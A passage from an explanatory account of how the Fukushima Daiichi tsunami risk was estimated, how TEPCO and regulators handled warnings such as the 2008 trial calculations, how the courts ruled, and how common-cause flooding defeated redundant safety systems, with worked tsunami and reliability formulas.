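Engineers also repeat the fifth step for the lowest water level, because the pumps could lose their supply if the sea fell below the intakes.

Two numbers measure the agreement in the second step. The first, K, is the geometric mean of the ratio between the recorded height R and the calculated height H at each of n places:

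log K = (1/n) × Σ log(R/H)

A perfect average match gives K = 1, and under the method K should be between 0.95 and 1.05. The second number, κ, measures how widely the individual ratios scatter, and it should be below 1.45. About two thirds of the recorded heights should then be within a factor of 1.45 of the calculated ones.

A model can pass this test and still underestimate the tsunami's height at the plant. The society acknowledges that even when K is exactly 1, there is a 50 per cent chance that the true height at the site was greater than the calculated one. The fourth step, which the society calls a parametric study, is meant to cover such errors. The society found that this step produces a design tsunami that is, on average, about twice as high as the historical ones.

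The parametric study does not vary the magnitude directly, though, and magnitude has a very large effect. The size of an earthquake depends on its seismic moment, M₀, which is the stiffness of the rock (μ) multiplied by the fault's length (L), width (W) and slip (D). The magnitude, Mw, follows from the moment, measured in newton-metres:

M₀ = μLWD

log M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1

A one-unit increase in magnitude means about 32 times the seismic moment, so engineers could not approximate a magnitude 9 earthquake by moving and tilting a magnitude 8 fault.

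In 2002 TEPCO ran 145 simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest water level, the 5.7 m estimate, came from a fault off Fukushima modelled on a 1938 earthquake, whose magnitude TEPCO rounded up from 7.9 to 8. The lowest, 3.6 m below O.P., came from a simulated repeat of the 1960 earthquake in Chile.

### The source that was not on the list

The Pacific plate slides beneath Japan at the Japan Trench, a trough in the sea floor that runs roughly parallel to the coast. The fault is shallow near the trench, and in some earthquakes there it slips slowly but a long way, which makes these earthquakes especially effective at generating tsunamis. The society calls them tsunami earthquakes.

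The method's appendix listed eight source regions along the Japan Trench and the southern end of the neighbouring Kuril Trench, each with the date and magnitude of its largest known earthquake. They included a shallow source near the trench in the north, based on the 1896 tsunami, and another in the south, based on the 1677 tsunami. The appendix listed no shallow source on the stretch of trench between them, which faces Fukushima Daiichi, because the records showed no large earthquake there. The only source off Fukushima was that of the 1938 earthquake, which was deeper and closer to land.

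The 1938 source was also much weaker than the 1896 one. The society modelled the 1938 source as a fault of 100 by 60 km that slipped 2.3 m, and the 1896 source as a fault of 210 by 50 km that slipped 9.7 m, which gave the 1896 fault about five times the seismic moment.

More simulations could not have exposed this gap, because the parametric study varied only the faults on the list. Running 1,000 simulations instead of 145 would have made the results for those faults more precise but given no information about a fault that wasn't listed. The method explicitly assumes that on coasts such as the Pacific coast, where earthquakes recur along the plate boundary, the largest earthquake in each source region "would have already occurred".

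The final check also relied on the historical record. It compared the design tsunami with historical tsunamis at the site, which had been only a few metres high, while some places further north had records of up to 38 m. The list of tsunami sources came from the same record, so any large tsunami missing from it would be left out of both the list and the check.

When Japanese engineers designed for earthquake shaking, they allowed for unknown sources. The IAEA explains that they assumed a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at nearly every nuclear plant, whether or not anyone had found a fault nearby. This gave those plants a minimum strength that did not depend on the local record. The JSCE method for tsunamis had no equivalent, such as a default trench earthquake opposite every site.

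It is debatable how much the method was to blame. According to the IAEA, the guidelines fix the earthquake sources, and a company should apply only those on the list. The society disagreed in its 2012 statement, saying that the method does not by itself produce a wave height for any site and that users must choose the earthquake sources and other conditions using the latest knowledge at the time.

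The text of the method partly supports the society. It set the historical magnitude as a minimum and allowed users to define source areas through their own detailed evaluation. But users were supposed to base that evaluation on knowledge such as the conditions of past earthquakes, and the method included a ready-made table of regions and magnitudes. A company could depart from the table, but it had to give its own reasons for adding an earthquake that no one had recorded. TEPCO's two official re-estimates used the table unchanged.

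The IAEA notes that the same simulation method gave realistic heights in the 2008 trial calculations, once TEPCO put a large source in the trench off Fukushima. The simulations were therefore not the main problem. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), which replaced the 2002 method, gives the rupture area of the 2011 earthquake as about 500 by 200 km. That is nearly 17 times the area of the 1938 fault used for the 5.7 m estimate.

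### From a dry site to a wet one

Engineers call a plant a dry site if everything important to safety stands above the design-basis flood, with allowance for tides, wind waves and any sinking of the ground. If the flood could rise above the ground, the plant is a wet site and needs permanent barriers, which count as safety equipment and must meet strict requirements for design, inspection and maintenance. Many countries prefer dry sites. IAEA guidance from 2003 recommends waterproofing at both kinds of site because of the cliff-edge effect, in which a flood slightly above the design level can cause much greater damage.

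By the 1966 estimate, Fukushima Daiichi was a dry site because its ground was above the 3.122 m design tsunami, but some of its equipment was lower. The National Research Council puts the emergency diesel generators of Units 1 to 5 at 2 m above O.P., which is consistent with the position of those in the turbine building basements. These generators would stay dry only as long as the ground around the buildings did.

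In 2002, the estimated tsunami height rose to 5.7 m, above the 4 m level of the pump yard. TEPCO responded by raising the pumps, which was reasonable if the estimate was right and the main buildings were safe. The 2008 trial calculations were the first to predict flooding of the ground around those buildings, and TEPCO was still reviewing them in March 2011.

No rule required TEPCO or NISA to settle the question sooner. Before the accident, Japan did not require operators to reassess a site's hazards comprehensively, either at fixed intervals or when new knowledge appeared. Under the 2006 national guidelines, a plant should withstand a tsunami that might strike "very scarcely" during its lifetime, but the guidelines did not define the phrase or specify a method. NISA asked operators to check their plants against these guidelines, and the tsunami part of the check for Fukushima Daiichi was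 not due until 2016. In the meantime, the main buildings kept their ordinary shutters, louvres and air intakes, as the plant had been designed on the assumption that the sea would not reach the ground they stood on.

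## Whether a flood of this size could have been foreseen

TEPCO's official estimates never put the sea above 6.1 m, because the JSCE method included no large earthquake source in the trench opposite the plant. Other Japanese scientists thought such a source could exist, and in 2008 TEPCO calculated what a tsunami from it would do to the site. People at the company had therefore considered a large flood, and the dispute is over how much weight their calculation deserved and what anyone should have done about it.

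### The 2002 statement

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion is the government body that assesses Japan's earthquake risks. In July 2002, five months after the JSCE method appeared, it published a long-term evaluation of the Pacific coast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench between Sanriku in the north and the Boso peninsula near Tokyo, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one.

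The headquarters counted three tsunami earthquakes along the whole trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. It had no reason to think one stretch safer than another, so it assumed that such earthquakes were equally likely anywhere along the trench. It estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that another would occur somewhere on the trench within 30 years. For any single stretch as long as one rupture, the chance was about 6 per cent, or one earthquake in about 530 years.

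The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method placed no tsunami source along the trench off Fukushima because the historical record showed no large tsunami earthquake there. But the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion assumed that the 400-year record was too short to rule one out.

As TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) stresses, the headquarters' evaluation gave a location and a magnitude but no wave source model, the detailed description of a fault's shape and slip that TEPCO needed to simulate a tsunami.

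### Research on the tsunami of 869

In July 869, an earthquake sent a tsunami across the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Historians call it the Jogan tsunami, after the era in which it happened. Chronicles described the flooding but didn't show how large the earthquake was or exactly where the fault slipped, so geologists had to work that out from the sand the water left inland.

Researchers' estimates of the tsunami grew over time. A 1990 study of the Sendai plain concluded that it had been smaller than one in 1611, and TEPCO relied on that study in a 1994 safety report to the government. In 2001 Minoura and colleagues placed the source off Miyagi, the prefecture to the north, and estimated a height of 2 to 4 m on the Fukushima coast. They also suggested that such tsunamis might recur every 800 to 1,100 years. In 2008 Satake and colleagues proposed two possible faults, with magnitudes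 of 8.3 and 8.4, extending from off Miyagi towards Fukushima. They added that surveys further south were needed to settle the matter.

In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) dispute that this was all new science. They point to a 1974 Russian catalogue of Pacific tsunamis, which gave the 869 earthquake a magnitude of about 8.6 and cited 19 earlier studies of it, the oldest from 1868. The catalogue shows that specialists had long known of a very large tsunami in the region, although it could not show how high the water had risen at TEPCO's site.

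From November 2009 to March 2010, TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand left by the 869 tsunami, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. The IAEA reports that the company drilled five boreholes. The three south of the plant contained no sand from 869, but the two north of it did, one of them up to about 4 m above sea level. TEPCO decided that this pattern did not fit the proposed faults and that more research was needed.

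The lack of tsunami sand deposits in the south is weak evidence against past large tsunamis there, since a tsunami leaves lasting deposits only where it can flood low ground and nothing later removes them. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the plant's site could not have had a record of large tsunami damage because a high cliff stood there until TEPCO cut it away.

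### The 2008 trial calculations

To check the plant against the 2006 guidelines, TEPCO's civil engineers had to decide how to treat the 2002 statement. They consulted outside experts. One said TEPCO should include an earthquake off Fukushima because nobody could rule it out, and another said the question was difficult.

The engineers also modeled the tsunami that could reach the plant. They had no source model for the area off Fukushima, so they took the one for the 1896 Sanriku earthquake and moved it down the trench until it was opposite the plant. Later in the year, Satake gave TEPCO a draft of his paper, and the engineers modeled tsunamis from his two faults as well. The results below come from the IAEA, with the official estimates and the 2011 tsunami for comparison.

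| Source | Magnitude | Size of fault | Water at the shore (above O.P.) | Water on the site (above O.P.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSCE method, 2002 and 2009 | 8.0 | 100 × 60 km | Up to 5.7 m, then 6.1 m | Main buildings dry |
| 869 earthquake, two versions | 8.3 and 8.4 | 100 × 100 km and 200 × 100 km | 8.7 to 9.2 m | Main buildings dry |
| 1896 earthquake, moved south | 8.3 | About 200 × 50 km | 8.4 to 10.2 m | 13.7 m in the north, 15.7 m in the south |
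| 11 March 2011 | 9.0 | About 500 × 200 km | About 13 m | Mostly 14 to 15 m around the main buildings |

In the trial calculations, the tsunami from either version of the 869 earthquake put the seawater pumps under several metres of water but left the reactor buildings dry. Only the tsunami from the relocated 1896 earthquake flooded the ground around the buildings, to a depth of 5.7 m at the southern end.

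### The decision to wait

On 10 June 2008 the engineers presented the 1896 result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and to Masao Yoshida, who then ran the department responsible for the plants' equipment. Yoshida was the site superintendent when the tsunami came. Muto asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to reduce the height of the water.

The engineers returned on 31 July with a rough proposal for an offshore breakwater that would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On its own it would lower the water at the pumps by only 1 or 2 m, but a longer breakwater combined with a seawall several metres high beside the buildings could keep the site dry. Asked about reflected waves, the engineers said the structure might send a larger wave towards neighbouring towns.

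Muto and Yoshida decided that the plant was safe under the JSCE method. They also decided that TEPCO would ask the JSCE to work out how to treat earthquakes in the trench, and would build whatever the revised method called for. They reported this to Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division. TEPCO explained the issue to the JSCE's tsunami subcommittee in February 2009 and formally requested the review that June. Its staff later told the National Research Council committee for *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) that they had expected the review to take about three years and the new method to appear in 2013. TEPCO would have recalculated its tsunami estimates and started any building work only after that.

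In August 2010 TEPCO also set up an internal working group on measures against tsunamis, but the group had not changed anything at the plant by March 2011.

### What NISA was told

NISA heard about the 869 tsunami well before it heard about the 15.7 m figure. On 24 June 2009, at a meeting of the expert panel reviewing TEPCO's interim earthquake report, a geologist from a government research institute asked why the report did not mention the 869 earthquake. TEPCO's answer covered only ground shaking, the subject of the report. NISA said tsunamis belonged in the final report, and a month later advised power companies to respond appropriately as the research progressed.

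NISA then asked TEPCO for a briefing. On 28 August and 7 September 2009, the company presented its results for the 869 tsunami and its plans for the survey. By TEPCO's account, NISA replied that the company did not have to use the tsunami as a basic case in its safety check, but ideally should mention it in some form.

The same account first mentions NISA receiving the calculation based on the 2002 statement at a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The earthquake headquarters was about to publish a new evaluation that would describe the 869 tsunami, and NISA wanted to know how TEPCO was responding. Its officials said they might issue an instruction, depending on the evaluation, but did not ask for immediate measures.

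This chronology comes from TEPCO, which had an interest in showing that it had kept the regulator informed. Even so, it shows that almost three years passed between the presentation to Muto and the one to NISA. It also shows that NISA knew from 2009 of a calculation that the pumps would be under water, and let TEPCO continue its research.

### TEPCO's case

TEPCO's defence begins with the fact that nobody had recorded a great earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. Geologists could explain this, because plates that grip each other weakly slide past each other before much strain builds up. TEPCO believed this was happening off Fukushima. On that view, modelling the 1896 earthquake farther south meant placing it where the conditions for it did not exist.

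Official bodies had declined to act on the 2002 statement. A committee of the Central Disaster Prevention Council, which sets the government's disaster policy, studied earthquakes along the trench for more than two years. It left out both the 869 earthquake and a great earthquake off Fukushima because it planned only for earthquakes known to recur. (The IAEA dates this decision to 2007, but TEPCO says the committee reported in January 2006.) The disaster plans of Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures also used smaller tsunamis.

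The council's decision helps TEPCO's case less than it seems to. The council was planning evacuations and relief for whole regions, so it was reasonable to prepare first for disasters that had happened repeatedly. A nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events. The IAEA gives about 10,000 years as the usual return period for the natural hazards that nuclear designers consider. The council could therefore be right to leave out an earthquake that a nuclear company ought to include.

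TEPCO also argued at the time that it had no source model of its own. The 15.7 m figure was based on a fault that had slipped elsewhere, and the employees who calculated it told the company's investigators that they had thought such a height unrealistic. They also believed the JSCE method already contained a large margin. TEPCO says it would have built protection against whatever height the society eventually chose.

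TEPCO's argument that it could not have foreseen the disaster is strongest on the earthquake itself. The 2011 rupture released about eleven times the seismic moment of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the trial calculation and ran through several regions that Japanese seismologists had treated as separate. The earthquake headquarters, whose warning TEPCO is accused of ignoring, still did not combine those regions in its revised evaluation of January 2011. After the accident, the headquarters admitted that it had not anticipated such an event.

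TEPCO's calculated maximum of 15.7 m is therefore close to the 2011 height of about 15 m partly by coincidence. In the calculation, the deep flooding was at the ends of the site, and the water in front of Units 1 to 4 reached no more than 9.3 m. In 2011 the water came over the whole seaward side.

According to TEPCO's later studies, the tsunami was so high at Fukushima Daiichi partly because waves from different parts of the fault happened to arrive together and reinforced one another. At Fukushima Daini, 12 km to the south, they arrived at different times, and the tsunami was about 9 m high. The IAEA accepts this explanation and says that nobody had realised it could happen. Synolakis and Kânoğlu reject a version of it, arguing that the shape of the sea floor or the land is a likelier cause of such a large difference over a short distance. A smaller wave would not necessarily have spared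 the buildings at Daiichi, because the water at Daini still reached 14.5 m at its highest point on land.

### The case that it was foreseeable

TEPCO's critics reply that the company only had to recognise that the sea might rise above 10 m, not predict the 2011 earthquake. Its own engineers had told it that the sea might rise that high.

NAIIC was the harsher of the two official Japanese inquiries. After 900 hours of hearings and 1,167 interviews, it called the accident manmade and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed a system in which the same bureaucracy promoted and regulated nuclear power. Synolakis and Kânoğlu consider its report perhaps the most realistic of the official accounts. But the report is stronger on institutions than on tsunamis, and it can't by itself establish how likely a flood looked in 2008.

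James Acton and Mark Hibbs wrote *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. They concluded that the plant could have survived if TEPCO and NISA had followed international practice. In their view, the company paid too little attention to evidence of past tsunamis and modelled the threat badly, and NISA failed to check its work. A senior NISA official confirmed to them that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed the company's simulations of how far a tsunami would run up the site.

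The tsunami engineers Synolakis and Kânoğlu hold, like the IAEA, that TEPCO should have assumed the region's largest known earthquake could occur opposite the plant. They trace the idea to a 1975 paper by the Japanese seismologist Masataka Ando, which showed that large earthquakes on the same plate boundary vary in size and do not simply repeat. From 2002 the IAEA advised engineers to consider earthquake sources within 150 km of a plant, and in 2010 it widened the radius to 300 km. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that plants so close together on one coast had different design earthquakes.

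The best evidence that a flood of this size could have been foreseen comes from the Onagawa plant, about 120 km up the coast from Fukushima Daiichi. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, considered the 869 tsunami when it chose the site level, without knowing how high the water had been there. It later studied the sand that the tsunami had left on the Sendai plain, in 1987, more than 20 years before TEPCO did its own survey. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to TEPCO. Onagawa is on a deeply indented coast that funnels tsunamis and has a long record of them, so its engineers had more reason to worry.

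The two engineers also criticise a presentation that TEPCO gave at a symposium in November 2010, after both trial calculations. TEPCO said it had confirmed the safety of its plants with the JSCE method, and gave a maximum water level of 5.7 m. The presentation matters mainly because TEPCO gave outsiders this reassuring estimate without the alarming one. Some of the engineers' technical objections are weaker. For example, they say that TEPCO designed for an earthquake of only magnitude 7.5, but its re-estimates used magnitude 8.

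### Warnings from other coasts and other plants

An engineer who looked beyond Japan had reason to expect an even larger earthquake. Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960 and Alaska a 9.2 in 1964, both where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, as at the Japan Trench. The IAEA argues that designers could have assumed a magnitude of 9 or more off Japan by comparing it with similar regions, and that international guidance had recommended such comparisons since the 1970s.

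In December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Stein and Okal in 2007, and McCaffrey in 2008, suggested that any subduction zone (a boundary where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another) might produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. The National Research Council found no sign that Japanese disaster planners had considered these papers. The papers were recent, however, and gave no estimate of how often to expect such an earthquake at a particular trench.

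Older magnitude scales also made the earthquake hazard in Japan look smaller than it was. These scales use only certain kinds of seismic wave, so their readings level off for very large earthquakes. The 2011 earthquake measures only 8.2 on one of them, according to the National Research Council. A list of old magnitudes that never went much above 8 was therefore poor evidence that larger earthquakes could not happen.

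Nuclear plants had also flooded before. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France, whose designers had not added wave height to the height of the highest tide. The 2004 tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras plant in India, although its reactor shut down safely. In October 1991 seawater leaked from a pipe in the basement of Unit 1's turbine building at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO responded by raising barriers and making some doors more watertight, but it intended these changes to protect against leaks inside the building.

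After the flooding at Madras, NISA and a second government safety organisation formed a study group on flooding, which TEPCO attended as an observer. In 2006 the group found that if a tsunami stood 1 m above the ground around a plant's main buildings for an unlimited time, much of the electrical equipment would fail. Reports by the second organisation in 2008 and 2010 found that a tsunami high enough to reach a plant could lead to core damage.

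TEPCO answers that the study group did not ask how likely such a flood was, and that the international network operators use to share incident reports had not marked Madras as significant for safety. Both points are fair about likelihood, but the incidents and studies did show what damage to expect if water got in. By the time Muto saw the 15.7 m figure in June 2008, TEPCO had good reason to know what several metres of water would do to the plant.

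When TEPCO's own engineers predicted a tsunami far higher than earlier estimates, the company asked for more studies. The National Research Council found this response "puzzling". TEPCO did raise its pumps both times the official estimate rose. After an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, it also built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi and installed fire-fighting equipment there that could inject water into the reactors.

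TEPCO's report suggests that the company lacked urgency partly because it wanted NISA's review of its plants to go smoothly. Its staff feared that measures based on assumptions nobody had formally agreed on would cause delays. TEPCO raised the pumps in response to an accepted method, whereas the 2008 figure came from a disputed one. This makes its response to the figure easier to understand, but it also means TEPCO treated agreement on the method as a condition for protecting the plant.

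### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have examined the same evidence in two cases against TEPCO's former executives. (A 2022 Supreme Court ruling on the state's liability turned on whether protection would have worked.)

Prosecutors twice decided not to bring criminal charges, but a panel of citizens overruled them. In 2016, court-appointed lawyers indicted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The charges concerned 44 patients and care-home residents who died after the evacuation.

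To convict, the judges had to be sure that each defendant could have foreseen the harm and had a duty to prevent it. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three executives in September 2019. It reasoned that the only certain way to avoid the accident would have been to stop the reactors before the tsunami, so the executives could be guilty only if they had grounds strong enough to oblige them to do that. In the court's view, the 2002 statement was not reliable enough, and regulations at the time did not require plants to be absolutely safe.

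The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, which ended the case against him, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final. The Supreme Court agreed that the 2002 statement was not the kind of information that would make the executives recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than 10 m.

The second case was a civil suit that shareholders brought on the company's behalf. They argued that the directors had broken their duty to manage TEPCO with proper care and should repay its losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay about 13.3 trillion yen. It found the 2002 statement credible enough that the directors of a nuclear company had to act on it. The judges found it acceptable for TEPCO to ask the JSCE for advice, but faulted it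 for doing nothing to protect the plant while it waited.

The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025 and ordered no payment. Like the criminal courts, it considered whether such a flood was foreseeable enough to justify shutting down the reactors, and it held that the 2002 statement had not given the directors sufficient grounds to do so. The shareholders' side said it would appeal.

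The two civil judgments also disagree with each other, so the difference between the criminal and civil standards of proof does not explain these results. The civil judgments differ over what action the evidence had to justify. Closing a plant that supplies millions of people requires much stronger grounds than fitting stronger doors or moving some equipment, and only the 2022 judgment gave weight to these smaller measures. The final acquittals mean that the executives committed no crime in keeping the reactors running, but they do not settle whether a careful engineer would have started on cheaper protection in 2008.

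### Predictable, and serious enough to act on

Nobody strictly predicted the flood of 11 March 2011. No official body in Japan had described a magnitude 9 earthquake along that part of the trench, and the scientists who thought one possible could not say when it would come. Designers rarely have that kind of knowledge about any hazard, so the practical test is whether the chance of water on the 10 m ground was high enough to justify precautions.

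In 2006, TEPCO's analysts published a trial calculation using a new probabilistic method that weights each possible earthquake according to expert opinion. According to the IAEA, it put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at Fukushima Daiichi at between one in 100,000 and one in a million. TEPCO regarded the calculation as a test of the method and did not treat the result as the real frequency, though if it was right, the company could reasonably leave the main buildings as they were.

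The earthquake headquarters' figures imply one large earthquake every 530 years or so on the stretch opposite the plant, about 19 times as frequent as the 10,000-year event that nuclear designers usually consider. Not every such earthquake would flood the buildings, since the 15.7 m result depended on where the fault was and how it slipped. But the flood would be rarer than the 10,000-year event only if fewer than about one in 19 of those earthquakes caused it. Anyone who found the 2002 statement even modestly credible should have judged the risk too high to leave unaddressed, especially after the 2006 study of what flooding would do to the plant.

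The IAEA mainly criticizes the lack of interim measures, which it says the operator and the regulator should take while they check a new estimate that is much higher than the old one. TEPCO could have doubted the 15.7 m figure and asked the JSCE to review it while still protecting some of its most vulnerable equipment.

A member of the earthquake headquarters gave TEPCO similar advice in 2008, when the company asked how to respond to the 2002 statement. He said TEPCO could take countermeasures or ignore the statement, but would need positive evidence to ignore it. He suggested looking for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast to show that no such tsunami had happened there. TEPCO looked and found sand from the 869 tsunami in two of its five boreholes.

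## How separate safety systems came to depend on one flood estimate

TEPCO's official tsunami estimate was 6.1 m, but on 11 March the water around the main buildings reached 14 to 15 m. That error explains why the sea reached the buildings, but not why nearly every power supply inside them failed within minutes. The designers had provided spare generators, panels and batteries so that no single fault would stop the cooling. A rival account therefore puts the main fault in the plant's design. On this view, the wrong estimate was so damaging because every layer of protection relied on it.

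### One comparison behind every layer

Only the seawater pumps were directly affected by changes in the flood estimate. According to the IAEA, they stood at 4 m because a pump needs enough water pressure at its inlet, and TEPCO raised them when the estimate rose. For everything else, it mattered only that the estimate was below the 10 m ground level, so the main buildings were expected to stay dry.

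Each layer did have some protection against more ordinary faults.

| Layer | Protection it had | What that protection presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pumps | More than one pump per unit, raised to suit the estimate | The sea would rise no higher than 6.1 m |
| Doors, shutters and air intakes | Some barriers against pipe leaks, added after 1991 | The sea would not reach the ground outside |
| Diesel generators | Two or three per unit, some of them air-cooled | Engines, panels and cooling pumps would stay dry |
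| Switchgear | At least two emergency panels per unit | One panel would always be usable |
| Batteries | Several separate circuits, with 8 to 10 hours of supply | The battery rooms would stay dry |
| Links between units | Power from the neighbouring unit | Only one unit would be in trouble |
| Emergency procedures | Other ways to inject water and release pressure | Power and instruments would still work |

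Most of these layers could have passed an inspection that checked them one at a time. International standards required emergency power to work even if any single component failed. The IAEA found that the plant's batteries and electrical distribution could withstand single failures, and that its emergency power systems formally complied with the standards of the time. But nobody had comprehensively studied how one cause could disable several systems at once. Such a study could have exposed the weakness of putting the switchgear for two air-cooled generators in a basement.

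Having six reactors on one site made the problem worse. The IAEA notes that most safety assessments count equipment shared between reactors as extra redundancy, because they assume that an accident will affect only one reactor. If a flood reaches all of them, the neighbouring unit will probably need that equipment too.

### A cliff edge at 10 metres

Japanese safety researchers had described this kind of vulnerability before the accident. In October 2008, less than three months after TEPCO's managers decided to wait for the JSCE's review, Sugino, Iwabuchi and colleagues (2008) presented a way to calculate the risk in their paper *Development of Probabilistic Methodology for Evaluating Tsunami Risk on Nuclear Power Plants*. They worked for the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body that helped NISA with technical reviews.

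Their method starts with a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that a tsunami will exceed each height. A fragility curve gives the probability that a piece of equipment will fail at each height. Analysts combine the two curves with a model of the plant to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

For earthquakes, the fragility curve usually slopes gently because the strength of equipment varies. For flooding, Sugino and colleagues used a threshold, assuming that a pump works until the water reaches it and then fails. They gave all the indoor core-cooling equipment the same threshold, the height of the building's openings.

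The researchers described two main outcomes. If the water reaches only the outdoor equipment, the plant loses its seawater pumps, but the steam-driven pumps can cool the core long enough to give the operators time to make repairs. If the water enters the building, the cooling systems inside fail as well. They calculated that core damage would follow in about 100 minutes unless someone restored cooling.

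At Fukushima Daiichi, a tsunami had to rise above roughly the 10 m ground level to flood the main buildings. A 9 m tsunami would have covered the seawater pumps but left the switchgear, the batteries and the three air-cooled generators dry. A tsunami a few metres higher could disable all of them, which is known as a cliff-edge effect. The earthquake lowered the ground, which reduced the tsunami height needed to flood the buildings.

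The real flooding threshold was less sharp than the model's. Half a metre of water outside a closed door leaks in more slowly than five metres, and one generator at Unit 6 kept running with shallow water around the unit's buildings. Even so, a small rise in the water near the threshold could do far more harm than the same rise a few metres lower.

Even a careful calculation of a design height doesn't reveal such an edge unless someone also asks what happens if the water rises a metre higher. The JSCE later acknowledged that its 2002 method had not considered what happens inside a plant's systems when a tsunami exceeds all expectations.

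### The assumption that blackouts would be short

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission assumed that workers could soon end a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, by repairing whatever had failed. Its 1990 safety guidelines required plants to cool their reactors safely through a "short-term" blackout. According to The Japan Times' *Long-term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011), the commission added in a note that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long one, because plants could expect to repair the transmission lines or the emergency power systems.

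The clause did not specify a length for "short-term", so in practice a company could satisfy the guidance without preparing for a blackout that lasted days. After the accident, a commission spokesman told The Japan Times that the rules were not binding. Kenzo Miya, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, replied that companies had to follow them strictly to get permission for new plants.

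Experience gave some support to the expectation of quick repair. *Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2012) describes a blackout in 2001 at the Maanshan plant in Taiwan, where salty fog cut the plant off from the grid. An electrical fault damaged the panel for one emergency generator, and the other generator failed to start. Workers connected a fifth generator, which the plant's two reactors shared, and restored power in about two hours.

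Maanshan recovered because its faults were separate and one set of panels was still intact. A flood can ruin the panels along with the generators. A large offshore earthquake can also bring down the grid and damage roads, which slows repairs when they are most urgent.

### Procedures that needed power and instruments

Emergency procedures should depend as little as possible on the equipment whose failure they are meant to address. The IAEA found that TEPCO's accident procedures assumed alternating current would always be available, from the unit or its neighbour. TEPCO also assumed that direct current would always be available to run the instruments and valves. The procedures therefore gave operators no other way to judge the state of a reactor when the instruments lost power.

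This gap arose from the limited range of accidents TEPCO had studied. TEPCO based its emergency procedures on generic guidelines an American owners' group had written in 1987, and used its own risk assessments to choose further measures. Those assessments covered only internal events at a single unit, such as equipment failures. The owners' group issued much fuller guidance in 2001. TEPCO obtained this guidance but did not adopt it, partly because the company believed its existing procedures were adequate.

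The measures for managing a severe accident, the fourth level of defence in depth, relied on supplies that belonged to the third level. The relief valves, which had to open before a fire engine could inject water, needed direct current and compressed gas. The valves for venting the containment needed power and compressed air.

TEPCO's risk assessment for Unit 6 estimated a 1.9 in 1,000 chance that operators would fail to vent the containment by hand. The IAEA considers this too low, because no procedure explained how to vent without power, compressed air, lighting or instrument readings. Staff had refresher training on severe accidents only once every three years, and Unit 1's operators practised mainly on a simulator of Unit 3, which had no isolation condenser.

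Even the fifth level, the response outside the plant, depended partly on the same electricity. The government's computer system for supporting emergency decisions took its readings from the plant's computer and failed when that computer did.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

A simple formula shows how much a shared cause weakens redundancy. Suppose that Q is the chance that a diesel generator will fail when the plant needs it. The beta-factor model divides these failures into two kinds. A fraction, β, comes from causes that disable every generator in the group, and the rest affect one generator at a time. The chance that two generators both fail is then approximately:

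P₂ = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, shared failures contribute 0.0005 to the chance that both generators fail, and independent failures contribute 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The total is about 5.9 in 10,000. If the generators were fully independent, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, so a shared fraction of 5% makes a double failure about six times as likely.

A third generator reduces the second term to ((1 − β)Q)³, which is less than one in a million, but does not change βQ. The total falls only to about 5.0 in 10,000, and adding more generators cannot bring it below βQ.

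This deliberately crude model ignores shared causes that disable only some of the group, as the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in its risk assessment handbook. A more detailed version adds a factor, γ, for the chance that a cause which disables two of three generators will also disable the third. If γ were 0.5, a third generator would cut the total to about 2.5 in 10,000, though shared causes would still set a minimum, at a lower level than before.

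Now add a flood that disables every generator and occurs with an annual frequency h. If the plant loses its grid connection f times a year for other reasons, the yearly frequency of a blackout is roughly:

R = h + f × Pₙ

Pₙ is the chance that all n generators fail when the plant needs them. For illustration, the table uses invented rates of one grid failure every ten years and one disabling flood every 1,000 years.

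| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent (per 10,000) | Chance that all fail, β = 0.05 (per 10,000) | Blackouts in 10,000 years without the flood | Blackouts in 10,000 years with the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.59 | 10.59 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10.50 |

With the flood included, going from two generators to four reduces the number of blackouts by less than 1 per cent. Better maintenance doesn't help much either, because it lowers Q and βQ but doesn't keep a generator running under water. The blackout frequency can't fall below the flood frequency h without measures against the flood or its effects.

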